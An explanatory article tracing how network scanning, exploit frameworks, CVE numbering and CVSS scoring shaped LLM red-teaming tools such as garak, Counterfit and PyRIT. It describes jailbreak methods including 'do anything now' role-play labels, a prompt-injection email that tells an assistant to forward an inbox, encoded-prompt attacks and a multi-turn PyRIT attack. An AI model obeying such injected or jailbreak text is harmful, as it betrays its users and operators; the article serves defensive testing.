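# From network scanners to model scanners: how software security conventions entered the testing of language models

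## How software security testing works, and how language models fail

Software security testing is the search for faults that would let someone make a program do what its owner does not want, such as hand over a password file or run a stranger's code. Over about thirty years, testers have settled on shared tools and habits. They run scanners that check machines for known faults, and they collect attacks in toolkits. They give each fault a public number and a severity score, and by convention they tell the supplier about a fault before making it public. Since about 2021, some testers have applied these tools and habits to large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on text that produce their output by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or word fragment.

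### Scanners and exploit frameworks

A computer on a network offers its services through numbered ports. Web servers usually listen on port 443, for example, and mail servers on port 25. A network scanner finds out which ports answer. The best known, Nmap, first appeared on 1 September 1997 as about 2,000 lines of code in the hacker magazine *Phrack*, according to Nmap's project history. In its default scan, Nmap sends a port a SYN, the packet that normally opens a connection. According to Nmap's *Port Scanning Techniques*, a SYN/ACK reply means that a program is listening, so the port is open, while a reset packet means that nothing is listening. If Nmap gets no reply after several tries, it marks the port as filtered, since a firewall has probably dropped the packets.

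The result is therefore an inference from replies, and it depends on where the tester scans from. Nmap's *Port Scanning Basics* warns that the states are not properties of the port itself, since port 135 may appear open from inside an office network and filtered from across the internet at the same time.

An open port is not itself a fault, so testers look for faults with a vulnerability scanner, of which Nessus is the standard example. Its author, Renaud Deraison, asked in March 1998 to reuse some of Nmap's code and had a pre-release version nine days later. Nessus consists largely of plugins, small programs that each test for a known problem. According to *Plugins*, from Tenable, the company behind Nessus, each plugin contains information about the vulnerability, a generic remedy and the algorithm for the test. Tenable's staff write a plugin when a new vulnerability becomes public. At one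 count, the company had published 291,531 plugins covering 111,328 numbered vulnerabilities. A clean Nessus report therefore means that the scan found none of the known faults it tested for, and it doesn't rule out faults that nobody has found yet.

Some testers also carry out the attack, to show that a fault matters. The code that takes advantage of a fault is an exploit, and the code that runs once the exploit has worked is its payload. According to O'Reilly's *Chapter 7. Metasploit*, before 2003 researchers published exploits in whatever programming language they liked, and changing a payload meant rewriting the source code. Metasploit, released that year, is an exploit framework, a toolkit in which attacks are interchangeable modules that testers can combine and run against many targets. A tester might pair an exploit for an old Windows fault with a payload that opens a command line,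 then later use the same payload with a different exploit.

Rapid7's *Metasploit Framework 3.0 RELEASED!* (2007) reports that the framework had 177 exploits and 104 payloads. The framework could also import results from Nmap and Nessus and match them to its modules. System administrators used it to verify that patches were in place, and vendors used it to check that old faults had not returned. Both uses depend on an exploit that works before the fix and fails after it.

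### Numbers, scores and disclosure

Different tools can exchange results only if they use the same name for each fault. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list provides these names. Each CVE record is a public numbered entry for one vulnerability in a product. In CVE-2014-0160, the first part is a year and the second a serial number. The list began in 1999 with 321 records and passed 240,000 by October 2024, according to MITRE's *CVE Program Celebrates 25 Years of Impact in Cybersecurity*. It has grown much faster since. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, cites 97,664 records for 2026 by the morning of 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025, and reports that the security company VulnCheck sees AI-assisted bug hunting as the main cause. Google's researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*.

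There are too many vulnerabilities for one office to number, so CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) share the work, each within a stated scope. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, counts more than 460 CNAs. Many are software suppliers that number the vulnerabilities in their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) give the CNA with the best-fitting scope, often the supplier, the first chance to assign a number. If the vulnerability is already public and that CNA declines or does not respond for 72 hours, the decision passes up the hierarchy.

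The same rules define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or as conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Two problems count separately if a supplier could fix them independently. Two missing checks in separate parts of a program therefore get two numbers, while a bad function in a library shared by fifty products gets one, because one correction to the shared code fixes it. A record must name at least one affected product and the type of vulnerability, and it should name the fixed versions. CNAs may not accept or refuse a case purely because of the type of technology, which explicitly includes artificial intelligence.

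The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions about how easy the attack is and what damage it does, and a formula turns the answers into a score. Security teams use these scores, along with other information, to decide what to fix first.

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a vulnerability privately to the supplier and publishes it after a fix or an agreed delay. For example, a finder might write to a company in March and agree on a date in June, when the company releases a fix and both sides publish. The delay keeps the details from attackers while customers have no defence, but it also leaves customers unaware that they are exposed, so finders usually set a deadline. The CVE Program doesn't prescribe a particular policy, but it lists the common elements, including an embargo while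 the supplier works on a fix and an advisory when the embargo ends. The intended result is a patch, a change to the software that removes a specific fault and that people can ship, install and check.

### The life of one bug

These conventions rest on five assumptions about a fault: it has a location, it is reproducible, someone can list the affected versions, a fix removes it, and a scan can confirm the fix. Heartbleed, a 2014 bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, fits all five. It was unusually widespread, affecting between 24 and 55 percent of popular encrypted websites, but the underlying mistake was a very common one.

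OpenSSL's heartbeat feature let one computer check that another was still there. The first sent a short message and a number giving its length, and the second sent the message back. OpenSSL's code didn't check that the number matched the message's actual length. Someone who sent four characters but claimed to have sent 500 received those four plus whatever was next to them in the other machine's memory, which might include passwords or the server's private encryption key. Because the length field has two bytes, one request could retrieve about 64 kilobytes. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues trace the feature to code that OpenSSL's developers added on 31 December 2011 and released in version 1.0.1 the following March. The fault was a missing length check at one identifiable point in the program.

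Neel Mehta of Google found the bug on 21 March 2014, and the Finnish security firm Codenomicon found it independently on 2 April. Two independent discoveries within two weeks are good evidence that the bug was a stable feature of the code. It was also reproducible, since a vulnerable server gave the over-long reply to anyone who sent the malformed request, although the bytes it returned varied with the contents of its memory.

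Disclosure went less smoothly than it is supposed to under the convention. Google repaired its own servers the day it found the bug and told OpenSSL eleven days later. A few large companies, such as CloudFlare and Akamai, received private warnings. Codenomicon reported the bug to Finland's national cyber security centre, which contacted OpenSSL on 7 April. Knowing that two groups had found the bug, the OpenSSL team released the corrected version the same day. Red Hat and Debian had less than a day's notice, and Ubuntu and Cisco learned of it when the public did.

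The bug was identified as CVE-2014-0160, and OpenSSL (2014) could list the affected versions in one line of its advisory. Only the 1.0.1 and 1.0.2-beta releases were affected, up to and including 1.0.1f and 1.0.2-beta1. The advisory told users to upgrade to 1.0.1g or, if they could not, to recompile the library without the heartbeat feature.

Tenable (2014) gives Heartbleed a CVSS version 3 score of 7.5 on its plugin page. The score adds a value for the attack to a value for the damage. The attack works over a network (0.85), has low complexity (0.77), and requires neither an account (0.85) nor any action by a victim (0.85). The product of these four numbers and a constant of 8.22 is 3.89. Heartbleed causes a serious loss of confidentiality (0.56) but does not alter data or interrupt service, so the damage value is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. The unrounded sum is 7.48, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5.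 Under the older version 2, the bug scored only 5.0 because analysts had entered the loss of confidentiality as partial. The score also reflects reproducibility, since "low complexity" in the CVSS specification means that an attacker can expect the attack to succeed repeatedly.

The fix removed the fault by adding a check that discards any heartbeat whose stated length exceeds its real length. It could not undo earlier theft, so an attacker who had copied a server's private key could keep using it. Of the sites still vulnerable 48 hours after disclosure, only 10 percent replaced their security certificates within the next month, and 14 percent of those reused the old key, which made the replacement useless.

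Tenable published its Heartbleed plugin on 8 April, a day after the patch. The plugin tests a server from outside, and its page names the matching Metasploit module. Tenable's *OpenSSL 1.0.1 < 1.0.1g Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2014) describes a second plugin for the same bug, which runs no test and relies on the version number that the software reports. The version check works only because the bug is tied to particular versions, and it can still be wrong. It would list a server running 1.0.1f without the heartbeat extension, even though that server does not have Heartbleed.

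The survey by Durumeric and colleagues gives the clearest example of how a *scan confirms a fix*. Their scanner sent an empty heartbeat request with a stated length of zero. A vulnerable server answered with a little random padding, while a patched one discarded the request, so the researchers could tell them apart without touching private memory. A bug in the scanner marked every machine as safe by default, so a test that timed out looked like a pass. The researchers estimated the resulting rate of missed cases at between 6.5 and 10.5 percent. In the part of the study where this error mattered most, they counted a server as repaired only if repeated scans agreed.

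With that care, the researchers could track how many websites remained vulnerable over time. Two days after disclosure, 11 percent of encrypted sites among the top million were still vulnerable, and nearly two months after disclosure, 3 percent were. The researchers could also run an experiment, which found that the patching rate was 47 percent higher among operators who had received a warning than among those who had not yet received one.

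### How a language model produces text

An LLM is software too, and the program around the model can have bugs like Heartbleed. But the model computes its answers using billions of numbers set during training, and no programmer wrote the rule that leads to a given reply.

The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the system draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. The system appends the token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

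Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and suppose, to keep it simple, that only two continuations are possible: "Canberra" with a probability of 90 percent and "Sydney" with 10. Most runs give the right city, and about one in ten does not. Operators can adjust this with a setting called temperature. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

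*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

"Canberra" has a 90 percent chance of being chosen at *T* = 1, nearly 99 percent at *T* = 0.5 and 75 percent at *T* = 2. When *T* is close to zero, the system almost always picks the top-scoring token. Even then, two runs can differ, because computers that process many requests at once may round their sums differently, and a tiny difference can decide a near-tie. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one different token can change the rest of a long answer. The supplier may also change the model. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) note in *garak*, a paper on a language model scanner modelled on Nmap, that suppliers update live systems, sometimes from one day to the next.

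Companies that build a product on an LLM steer it with a system prompt, a text that the model receives before the user's first message. A shop might instruct the assistant to discuss only orders and never promise a refund. The model receives the system prompt, the user's messages and any documents it has fetched as one sequence of tokens, with markers between the parts. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority, but this is a learned tendency, whereas an operating system can refuse a program access to a file however the request is worded.

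### Jailbreaks, prompt injection, leaks and invented facts

What counts as a security failure in an LLM application depends partly on whose wishes it defeats. Derczynski and colleagues call the idea of an AI vulnerability "nebulous". Drawing on earlier work, they describe an attack as involving a conflict between the application's builder, its user and text from outside tools, and they conclude that something can be called an attack only if the builder's intentions are known. The CVE definition of a vulnerability also depends on policy, but OpenSSL did not need to publish a policy for people to agree that servers should keep their private keys secret. Agreement is harder to reach for LLMs. Writing malware on request is plainly a failure in a shop's chatbot, but a security company may want its research tool to do it.

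In a jailbreak, a user prompts a model to comply with requests that its developer trained it to decline, for instance by asking it to play a character who has no rules. One well-known family of such prompts is called "do anything now".

In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the model will read, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email, and one message tells the assistant to forward the rest of the inbox to a stranger. Some authors, including Derczynski and colleagues, use the term more broadly and speak of "direct" prompt injection when the user types the instructions.

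Data leakage occurs when a model reveals information it should not, however this happens. A model may repeat passages from its training data, including personal details, or reveal its system prompt. It may also pass on private documents that it has open. In the email example, the injection is intended to cause such a leak.

Language models can invent facts without any attacker involved, a failure often called hallucination. A model can produce a convincing court case or medical reference that does not exist, because it generates likely text, which is not necessarily true. This can still create a security problem. Models that help with programming sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist, and an attacker can publish a package under one of those names and wait for people to install it.

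Some language model failures resemble ordinary software faults. If an email assistant may send messages without asking, or if the application around it loads web content from any address the model writes, private data can leak. An engineer can find the flaw in the code, fix it, ship the change and test it. Careless handling of other customers' documents is the same kind of fault.

A model's readiness to be talked into something is a tendency whose frequency varies with the wording and from run to run, whereas the missing check in OpenSSL was either present or absent. Jailbreaks, invented facts and the repetition of training data are all failures of this kind. The repeated data is spread through the model's numbers, so nobody can delete it like a file. A developer can train the model further or add a safety classifier, a separate AI system that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it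 classifies as dangerous. Either may make a failure much rarer, but further training also changes the model's behaviour on unrelated requests.

Prompt injection involves both the model's tendencies and the software around it. Obeying a sentence in a stranger's email is a tendency of the model, but what the model can then do with the inbox depends on permissions that an engineer has set. Similarly, inventing package names is a tendency, but a program can check whether a particular name exists by looking it up in the package index.

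## garak: a network scanner's design applied to language models

Leon Derczynski, a professor of natural language processing at the IT University of Copenhagen, wrote garak, a free and open-source scanner for language models, in the spring of 2023. The name stands for Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit, and red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. According to the software index Ecosyste.ms, garak's code repository dates from 10 May. The first release followed on 13 June. Jensen (2024), in *ITU-forsker udvikler software til at sikre store sprogmodeller*, reports that Derczynski did the work during parental leave and now maintains garak with a team at the chip company NVIDIA.

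At that time, testers mostly learned about attacks on language models from Twitter and Discord, or from code that researchers had published with their papers. Derczynski and colleagues write in their June 2024 paper on garak that much of this code needed significant changes before it would run against a different model. Testers of ordinary software had faced a similar problem with exploits before Metasploit. Erick Galinkin, a co-author of the paper, had earlier led the AI research team at Rapid7, the company behind Metasploit, according to the notes for his and Derczynski's August 2024 session at the DEF CON hacker conference.

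### From prompt to hit log

A garak scan sends prompts to a target and analyses what comes back, just as an Nmap scan sends packets to a machine and analyses the replies.

Garak connects to its target through a plugin called a generator, which does the job that a network connection does for Nmap. Nmap can reach most machines in the same way because they follow the same protocols. Model suppliers have their own interfaces, so garak has a separate generator for each of the main suppliers and a general one for other web services. The target need not contain a language model. For trying out new plugins, the developers supply a dummy target that always returns an empty answer. According to the late 2024 version of the project's front page, NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the dummy fails any test that requires an answer, such as one in which the target has to refute a contentious claim.

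Garak's probes correspond to the plugins of Nessus and the exploit modules of Metasploit. Each probe targets one kind of failure and may send thousands of prompts in a run. According to garak's *Writing a Probe*, contributors should state a new probe's goal, its source (preferably an academic paper, otherwise a blog or social media post), its risk categories and whether it should run by default. A Nessus plugin includes similar information and a remedy. Garak's probes have no field for a remedy, which suits faults that rarely have one specific fix.

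Detectors score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is a hit. In Nessus, one plugin contains the whole test, including the interpretation of the result. Garak separates interpretation from probing so that several probes can share a detector. The comparison with Nmap is weakest at the interpretation step. Nmap can interpret a SYN/ACK packet because the protocol gives that reply one meaning, but a paragraph of English has no such predefined meaning, so each detector needs its own rule for what counts as a failure.

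Buffs change a probe's prompts before garak sends them, for example by putting them in lower case, paraphrasing them or translating them into another language and back. Derczynski and colleagues compare this to fuzzing, in which testers feed a program many altered inputs to try to make it misbehave. Success in fuzzing is often easy to detect because the program crashes. A language model keeps running normally after giving a harmful answer, so buffs can increase the number of attempts, but a detector still has to identify which ones succeeded.

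The harness runs the whole procedure. By default, it takes one probe at a time, sends that probe's prompts, and runs the probe's listed detectors on the answers. An evaluator then counts the passes and failures. The complete report records every attempt, while the hit log records only those that a detector marked as failures. A summary can also be read in a web browser.

The hit log from one scan of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 had 11,426 entries. These do not each count as a vulnerability under the CVE rules, because the scan sent each prompt ten times and many prompts were variations on a single idea, so the same weakness could fill hundreds of lines. The summary also depends on how the user groups the probes. They can be grouped by the OWASP Top 10, a list of the main risks in LLM applications, but Derczynski and colleagues point out that another grouping would concentrate the failures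 in different places. Users can also send their findings to the AI Vulnerability Database, a public archive. In *AVID Announces Integration with garak, a Vulnerability Scanner for LLMs*, Derczynski and Anderson present this integration as a step towards common standards.

### An antivirus string, a role-play tag and a missing package

How much a hit means depends on the detector. Three of garak's probes show how widely detectors differ.

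The oldest idea among them comes from antivirus software. The EICAR test string is a harmless line of 68 characters that antivirus programs treat as a virus by agreement, so that people can test their scanner without handling real malware. Garak's EICAR probe tries to make the target output this string. The detector looks for the exact characters, so a hit is almost certainly correct. It shows that nothing between the model and the user blocked the string. A pass is harder to interpret, because an antivirus filter may have blocked the string, or the model may have declined or got a character wrong.

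Even a definite hit matters only if the application was expected to scan for viruses. garak's documentation limits the EICAR probe to "models expected to do antivirus scanning", which excludes most chatbots. The developers have moved the probe from a module named after known bad signatures to one named after antivirus and spam scanning. The probe no longer runs by default and has the lowest priority, tier 9. Its new module also contains similar tests for spam and phishing filters, which use their own standard test strings.

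Role-play jailbreaks give the detector much less evidence. Many "do anything now" (DAN) prompts tell the model to label the answers of the character it plays. The main detector searches for such labels, including "DAN:" and "DAN Mode enabled". If one appears, the model has probably accepted the role. garak's documentation describes these detectors as a means of "guessing" whether the prompt worked, and a hit as a "possible jailbreak".

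The label search can count a hit when a model prints the label and then declines the request, and it can miss a forbidden answer given without the label. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* acknowledges that failures without the expected text point to cases the detector does not cover. garak therefore pairs the label search with a second detector, which looks for the absence of a refusal. This catches some unlabelled answers, but it still infers meaning from wording.

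The third probe requests code and checks whether the code relies on software packages that do not exist. The detector picks out the package names and compares them with a list from the relevant registry, such as PyPI for Python. The 2024 paper describes a check against the registry itself, but the current detectors use saved copies, and the copy for Python dates from 31 October 2024.

An old copy of the registry has an advantage when an attacker publishes malware under the name of an invented package that a model keeps recommending. A check against today's registry would find the package and pass the answer, but the saved copy does not contain it, so the detector still reports a hit. The disadvantage is that the detector also treats every honest package published since October 2024 as invented. garak's documentation describes this error and the opposite one, in which the detector misses an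 invented name because someone had registered it before the date of the list. Recent models are more likely to know packages that are newer than the list, so false alarms should grow as the copy ages. The documentation's introduction is also out of date and still gives December 2021 as the date of the default Python list.

A hit from this detector also does not mean that an attack would work. According to an account published by USENIX, the computing systems association, the attack depends on the model giving a later user the same invented name, so a name it invents only once is of little use to the attacker.

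Some detectors avoid a difficult judgement because the probe's question makes wrong answers easy to recognise. One probe asks whether a number is prime and uses only primes, so its detector can count any answer that starts with "No" as wrong without doing arithmetic. The hit log includes such an answer about 7253, with false divisors. This approach works less well for malware. In another entry, the prompt requested code to read an encrypted password file, and the detector counted any code as a hit. Such a hit doesn't show whether the program would run, or whether an administrator might have a good reason to want it.

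### atkgen, a probe that replies

Most of garak's probes go through a fixed list of prompts. These lists become less useful over time because a model developer can train a model to refuse the particular prompts on a public list while similar prompts continue to work. OpenSSL's developers, by contrast, could not stop a scan from detecting Heartbleed without fixing the bug or disabling the feature that contained it. Derczynski and colleagues expect scores on a fixed set of prompts to rise over time as the set becomes less representative of real attacks.

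In 2024, garak's developers offered atkgen, short for attack generation, in which a second language model writes the prompts. To train it, they started with conversations in which people hired by the AI company Anthropic had tried to provoke a chatbot. They used a toxicity classifier to select the conversations in which the chatbot gave a toxic reply. From these they paired each chatbot reply with the human's next message, and trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to produce the message when given the reply.

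During a scan, the attack model and the target take turns. The attack model receives only the target's latest reply, so it cannot plan ahead or return to an earlier subject. The same toxicity classifier then scores the target's replies, and a score above 0.5 counts as toxic. In 2024, this simple method produced some toxic output from all seven targets for which the paper reports results.

| Target | Responses classed as toxic |
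|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 26.7% |
| GPT-2 | 17.0% |
| GPT-3 | 10.5% |
| Wizard uncensored | 5.7% |
| Vicuna | 3.8% |
| GPT-4 | 2.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.0% |

These figures describe models that are several generations old, and they are less precise than they look. The paper's text gives ten conversations per target, but the table's caption gives twenty. With five target responses per conversation, the total would be 50 or 100. Neither total fits all the percentages, since 50 responses allow only multiples of 2 percent and 100 allow only whole numbers. Some conversations may have been shorter, since garak's older user guide says that a conversation stops early if the target repeats itself. If the total was around 100, GPT-3.5 gave one toxic response and GPT-4 gave three. That difference is too small to show that GPT-4 was easier to provoke, but the gap between either of them and OPT is too large to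 attribute to chance.

Another problem is that the attack model and the detector depend on the same classifier, so they share its mistakes. garak's documentation presents this arrangement as consistent because both use the same definition of toxicity. But if the classifier wrongly treats a harmless phrase as toxic, the training data will include conversations that led to that phrase, and the attack model will learn to elicit it. Derczynski and colleagues describe the classifier's quality as unknown and add that many target models had probably been trained on the Anthropic conversations as examples of what to avoid. They suggest retraining the attack model on garak's own hit logs as a remedy. In 2026, the default attack model is still a version of GPT-2.

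### Why a failure presupposes a policy

Garak's developers can write a detector for toxic language, but they cannot know whether a given application is supposed to avoid it. Derczynski and colleagues judge an attack by the builder's intentions and conclude that "if no policy exists for the model, there is no failure mode".

In one example from the hit log, the prompt contains a line from a pop song in a simple letter-substitution code, presents it as a secure system message and tells the model to decode it. The model does so, and garak records a hit. This behavior would be useful in a puzzle app, but it is a weakness for a company that filters incoming messages for forbidden requests, because an attacker could write the request in code and pass the filter. The late-2024 front page reports that ChatGPT was much more susceptible to encoded prompts than the older, weaker text-babbage-001. This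 is probably because ChatGPT could read more of the codes, so its higher failure rate partly measures ability. The encoding tests have nevertheless been popular enough for Microsoft to build a version into its own toolkit, PyRIT, which it describes in *Garak Scenarios*.

One good objection to the argument is that a model's output can hurt people whatever its builder intended. Someone who follows invented medical advice can be harmed even if the supplier never prohibited such advice. Derczynski and colleagues partly allow for this when they write that getting such content from a model without a policy "may be bad form" but is not a security issue. Their claim is therefore about what counts as a security issue, and it leaves open whether the output is harmful.

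The other objection is that some policies are unwritten. A shop may never have stated that its assistant must not reveal one customer's orders to another, but anyone would call that a failure. The CVE rules include implicit policies, and the argument is more convincing if "policy" includes them too. It is then strongest where reasonable builders disagree, as they do about swearing, malware samples and medical questions.

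A user can run garak without stating any policy, and the report will still mark answers as failures. The user has then adopted the views of whoever wrote the probes on what counts as a failure. Derczynski began work on this problem in October 2024. The code proposal *experimental feature* (leondz, 2024), from Derczynski's account, describes a scan that would try to establish the target's content policy before the security tests begin.

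garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* develops that idea into a method, which the developers still described as experimental and incomplete in July 2026. It starts from a catalogue of things a model might do, such as using hate speech or giving out product keys for software. The scan first asks for each behaviour directly, without any trick. If the model complies, garak records that behaviour as part of the model's policy. These direct requests serve as a control, because if a model writes insults for anyone who asks, getting insults from a role-play prompt doesn't show that the role-play had any effect.

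The word "policy" has changed meaning. In the 2024 paper it meant what the builder wants, and in context-aware scanning it means what the model does when nobody attacks it. Under the newer definition, a model that helps every user write malware has a policy of helping, even if its builder would strongly object. The code does let an operator write down an intended policy, marking each behaviour as allowed, forbidden or left open, and compare it with the observed one. That comparison would find faults that appear without an attack. It also returns the decision about what counts as a fault to the operator, the only person able to make it.

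Context-aware scanning also separates an attack's technique from its intent, the behaviour the attacker wants. A tester can combine one role-play technique with many forbidden behaviours, much as a Metasploit user can combine one exploit with different payloads.

### From "nmap for LLMs" to version 0.18.0

At the end of 2024, garak's front page described the tool as "nmap for LLMs" for readers who knew Nmap. The December 2026 version adds Metasploit to the comparison and weakens it to "garak does somewhat similar things". The stated target of the test also changed from "an LLM" to "an LLM-backed application". NVIDIA says the current release, 0.18.0, has more than 190 probes.

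The newer wording is more accurate. Nmap's default scan identifies the services a machine offers without trying to break them, while garak's probes, like Metasploit's modules, try to make something go wrong. The reference to applications reflects a wider range of tests. In 2024, Derczynski and colleagues excluded problems in the surrounding system, such as code execution and poor access controls. The current list includes probes for attacks on downstream systems and for agents, applications in which a model can take actions. An engineer may be able to trace a hit from these probes to a permission or a line of code that has an ordinary fix.

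Scoring has changed most, though the basic figure is still the attack success rate, the share of answers that a detector marked as hits. Garak now sends each prompt five times by default, and with at least 30 results it adds a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation between runs. According to garak's *Reporting*, the interval allows for a detector's mistakes only where the developers have measured them, and otherwise assumes the detector is perfect.

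A success rate of 20 percent can describe quite different situations, because an attacker who fails can try again. Suppose that a probe has five prompts and garak sends each of them five times. If every prompt works once, there are five hits in 25 answers, and an attacker with five attempts succeeds with any prompt. If one prompt works every time and the others never do, the rate is also 20 percent, but four of the five prompts are useless. To separate these cases, the developers have added a measure called hit@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, averaged over the prompts. They took the method from work by Chen and colleagues in 2021 on models that write code. For a prompt with *n* answers and *c* hits, the estimate is

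hit@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. For *k* = 5, the result is 100 percent in the first example and 20 percent in the second.

Garak also compares the target with a reference group of recent models. The result, a Z-score, is the target's pass rate minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (how much its members differ). If the group passes a test 60 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points, a target that passes 75 percent of the time scores +1. That is much better than average, although the target still fails one time in four. In garak's *Calibration*, the developers explain that a model can have an excellent Z-score and a poor pass rate when models in general do badly. They choose reference models of different sizes, with no more than two from any supplier,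 and prefer models that anyone can download, so the group's average is not the average of all models in use.

The pass rate and the Z-score each receive a grade from 1 to 5, where 5 is best, and the lower grade is used. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* describes how to combine these grades into a single score, using only the two most important tiers of probes. The method takes the harmonic mean of the grades in each tier, which gives low grades extra weight, and then averages the two means, weighting tier 1 twice as heavily as tier 2. For example, tier 1 grades of 5, 5 and 2 have an ordinary average of 4.0 but a harmonic mean of 3.3. With a tier 2 mean of 4.0, the final score is 3.6.

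Garak's tiers reflect a judgement about what matters. Garak's documentation places the test for invented Dart packages in tier 1, and NVIDIA's *probe reference* places atkgen in tier 2. The EICAR test has the most certain detector of all, but it does not affect the score.

### Using garak as a release gate

Software companies often run automatic tests before each release and hold it back if a test fails. Garak fits easily into this procedure, and Derczynski and colleagues list development pipelines among its uses. Idvorkin AI Tools, a personal site of notes on AI software, recommends running the same probes on every new model release and comparing the scores. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026), written for the software company Red Hat, describes a team that has just shipped an internal chatbot and wants a simple way to test it for jailbreaks. Red Hat's *Chapter 5. Test model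 safety with automated risk assessment* covers automated tests of a model, with or without guardrails, and lists the tests under a setting named "benchmarks".

That word conflicts with the 2024 paper, which calls it "pointless" to treat garak's results as a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing systems. Users choose their own probes and settings, so two scans may have little in common, and a failure that matters in one application may be irrelevant in another. Derczynski has not always been so strict about this. Three months after the paper, Jensen quoted Derczynski as wanting LLM makers, like the makers of any other software, to aim for a good score from security assessment tools.

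The two positions are compatible if the score measures change in one application. A team can scan its chatbot before and after an update, with the same version of garak and the same settings, and investigate any probe that has started to produce more hits. Vendors used Metasploit in a similar way, to check that old faults had not returned. But an old exploit either works or fails, while a jailbreak may go from three hits in fifty to five without any real change in the model. Blocking a release over every small rise would stop many harmless updates, so the team has to consider the confidence intervals and read the hits.

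A fixed pass mark is harder to defend. Garak's developers warn that relying on the combined score instead of the full report is a security risk "without exceptions". They also state that no garak score is stable over time. An unchanged model will usually score worse with a newer version of garak, so a team that updates the scanner between releases could easily blame the model for the lower score. To prevent misleading comparisons, the scoring program prints a checksum, a short code that differs if two runs are not comparable.

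A good score also doesn't mean that a model is free of known weaknesses, even those that garak tests for. Derczynski and colleagues call LLM vulnerabilities an open class, meaning that nobody can list them all, even for one model. A clean Nessus report has a similar limit, but when Nessus tests a server for Heartbleed and the test works properly, the result settles whether that server has Heartbleed. A garak probe for role-play jailbreaks tries a limited number of wordings, each a limited number of times. The wordings are public, and a developer may have trained the model to refuse exactly those. The probe can then report no hits even though a user who invents a new character for the model to play could still get the answer that the developer meant to prevent.

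## Counterfit and PyRIT: exploit frameworks for AI models

Microsoft has released two toolkits that apply the main idea of Metasploit, interchangeable attack modules, to AI models. Counterfit came out in May 2021 and mainly attacks classifiers, which assign inputs to categories. PyRIT followed in February 2024 and attacks generative models, which produce text, images or sound. Both can run broad scans as garak does, but they also suit a tester pursuing one goal against one system.

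### Counterfit and its academic attacks

A classifier such as a spam filter might rate one email as 97 percent likely to be spam and another as 3 percent. By 2021, researchers had published many algorithms for attacking such models. In an evasion attack, the algorithm changes an input slightly until the classifier gets it wrong. In a model-stealing attack, it sends the model many inputs and uses the answers to build a copy. Software libraries such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and TextAttack contained such algorithms, but using them took some knowledge of machine learning.

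Counterfit gave those libraries a command-line interface, with terms and a workflow similar to Metasploit's. A tester picks a target and an attack, sets some options and runs it, without needing to know how the model works internally. The tool began as a collection of scripts, each written for one model, which Microsoft's staff then generalised. By launch, Microsoft was regularly running Counterfit against its own AI services. It had also surveyed 28 organisations, 25 of which reported that they lacked the right tools to secure their AI systems. The survey suggests that security staff wanted help, although Microsoft had an interest in that result because it was launching such a tool. Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021) announced an updated version that December, together with a framework for assessing AI security risks.

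Counterfit's commands resembled Metasploit's more than its attacks did. A Metasploit module sends an exploit that its author worked out in advance, whereas many evasion algorithms search for an attack while they run. They change the input, check the new score and keep the change if the score moves in the desired direction. For example, they keep a change that lowers an email's spam score from 97 to 80. The attack succeeds when the filter lets the email through.

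This works because a classifier returns numbers that an attacker can follow, but a language model's reply comes with no such score. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) quotes a professional tester whose team had to find new tools for "when the output is no longer a number, but text".

Microsoft (2024) similarly concluded that Counterfit remained useful for older kinds of model but didn't meet the company's needs for generative ones. Testers now had to look for offensive or invented content as well as security faults. They also had to repeat their attempts, since the same input could produce different outputs. The applications also varied widely in how they were built.

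### One harmless test, step by step

PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool) started, like Counterfit, as a set of one-off scripts, which Microsoft's testers began writing in 2022. To see how its parts work together, suppose a shop has told its assistant to discuss only orders, and a tester wants to know whether a customer could get it to write a poem about the sea.

PyRIT sends messages to a target, the assistant under test, which can be a bare model or a complete application. If necessary, it can reach an application by operating its web page through an automated browser. The tester writes the objective and a few opening messages, known in PyRIT as a dataset.

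A converter can change a message before PyRIT sends it, as buffs do in garak. It might translate the request for a poem into Danish, in case the assistant follows the shop's rule less strictly in that language. Testers can stack converters, so that one translates the message and the next encodes it.

The attack strategy determines what happens next. In a single-turn attack, PyRIT sends the message, scores the reply and stops. In a multi-turn attack, a second model reads the reply and writes the next message. In this example, the assistant might answer the first request by saying that it can help only with orders. The reply then goes to a scorer, which can be a simple rule, a classifier or a third model that answers a question, in this case whether the reply contains a poem about the sea. It doesn't, so the attack model asks for a gift note to go with a seaside print, preferably in four rhyming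 lines. The assistant writes four lines about waves, and the scorer records a success.

PyRIT stores all the messages and scores in a database, called its memory, so the tester can read how the assistant came to write the poem. A gift note is arguably part of an order, so the tester may decide that the assistant did nothing wrong. The Talk Python podcast page *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT* describes how a person can intervene at two points, by editing the attack message and by deciding the final score.

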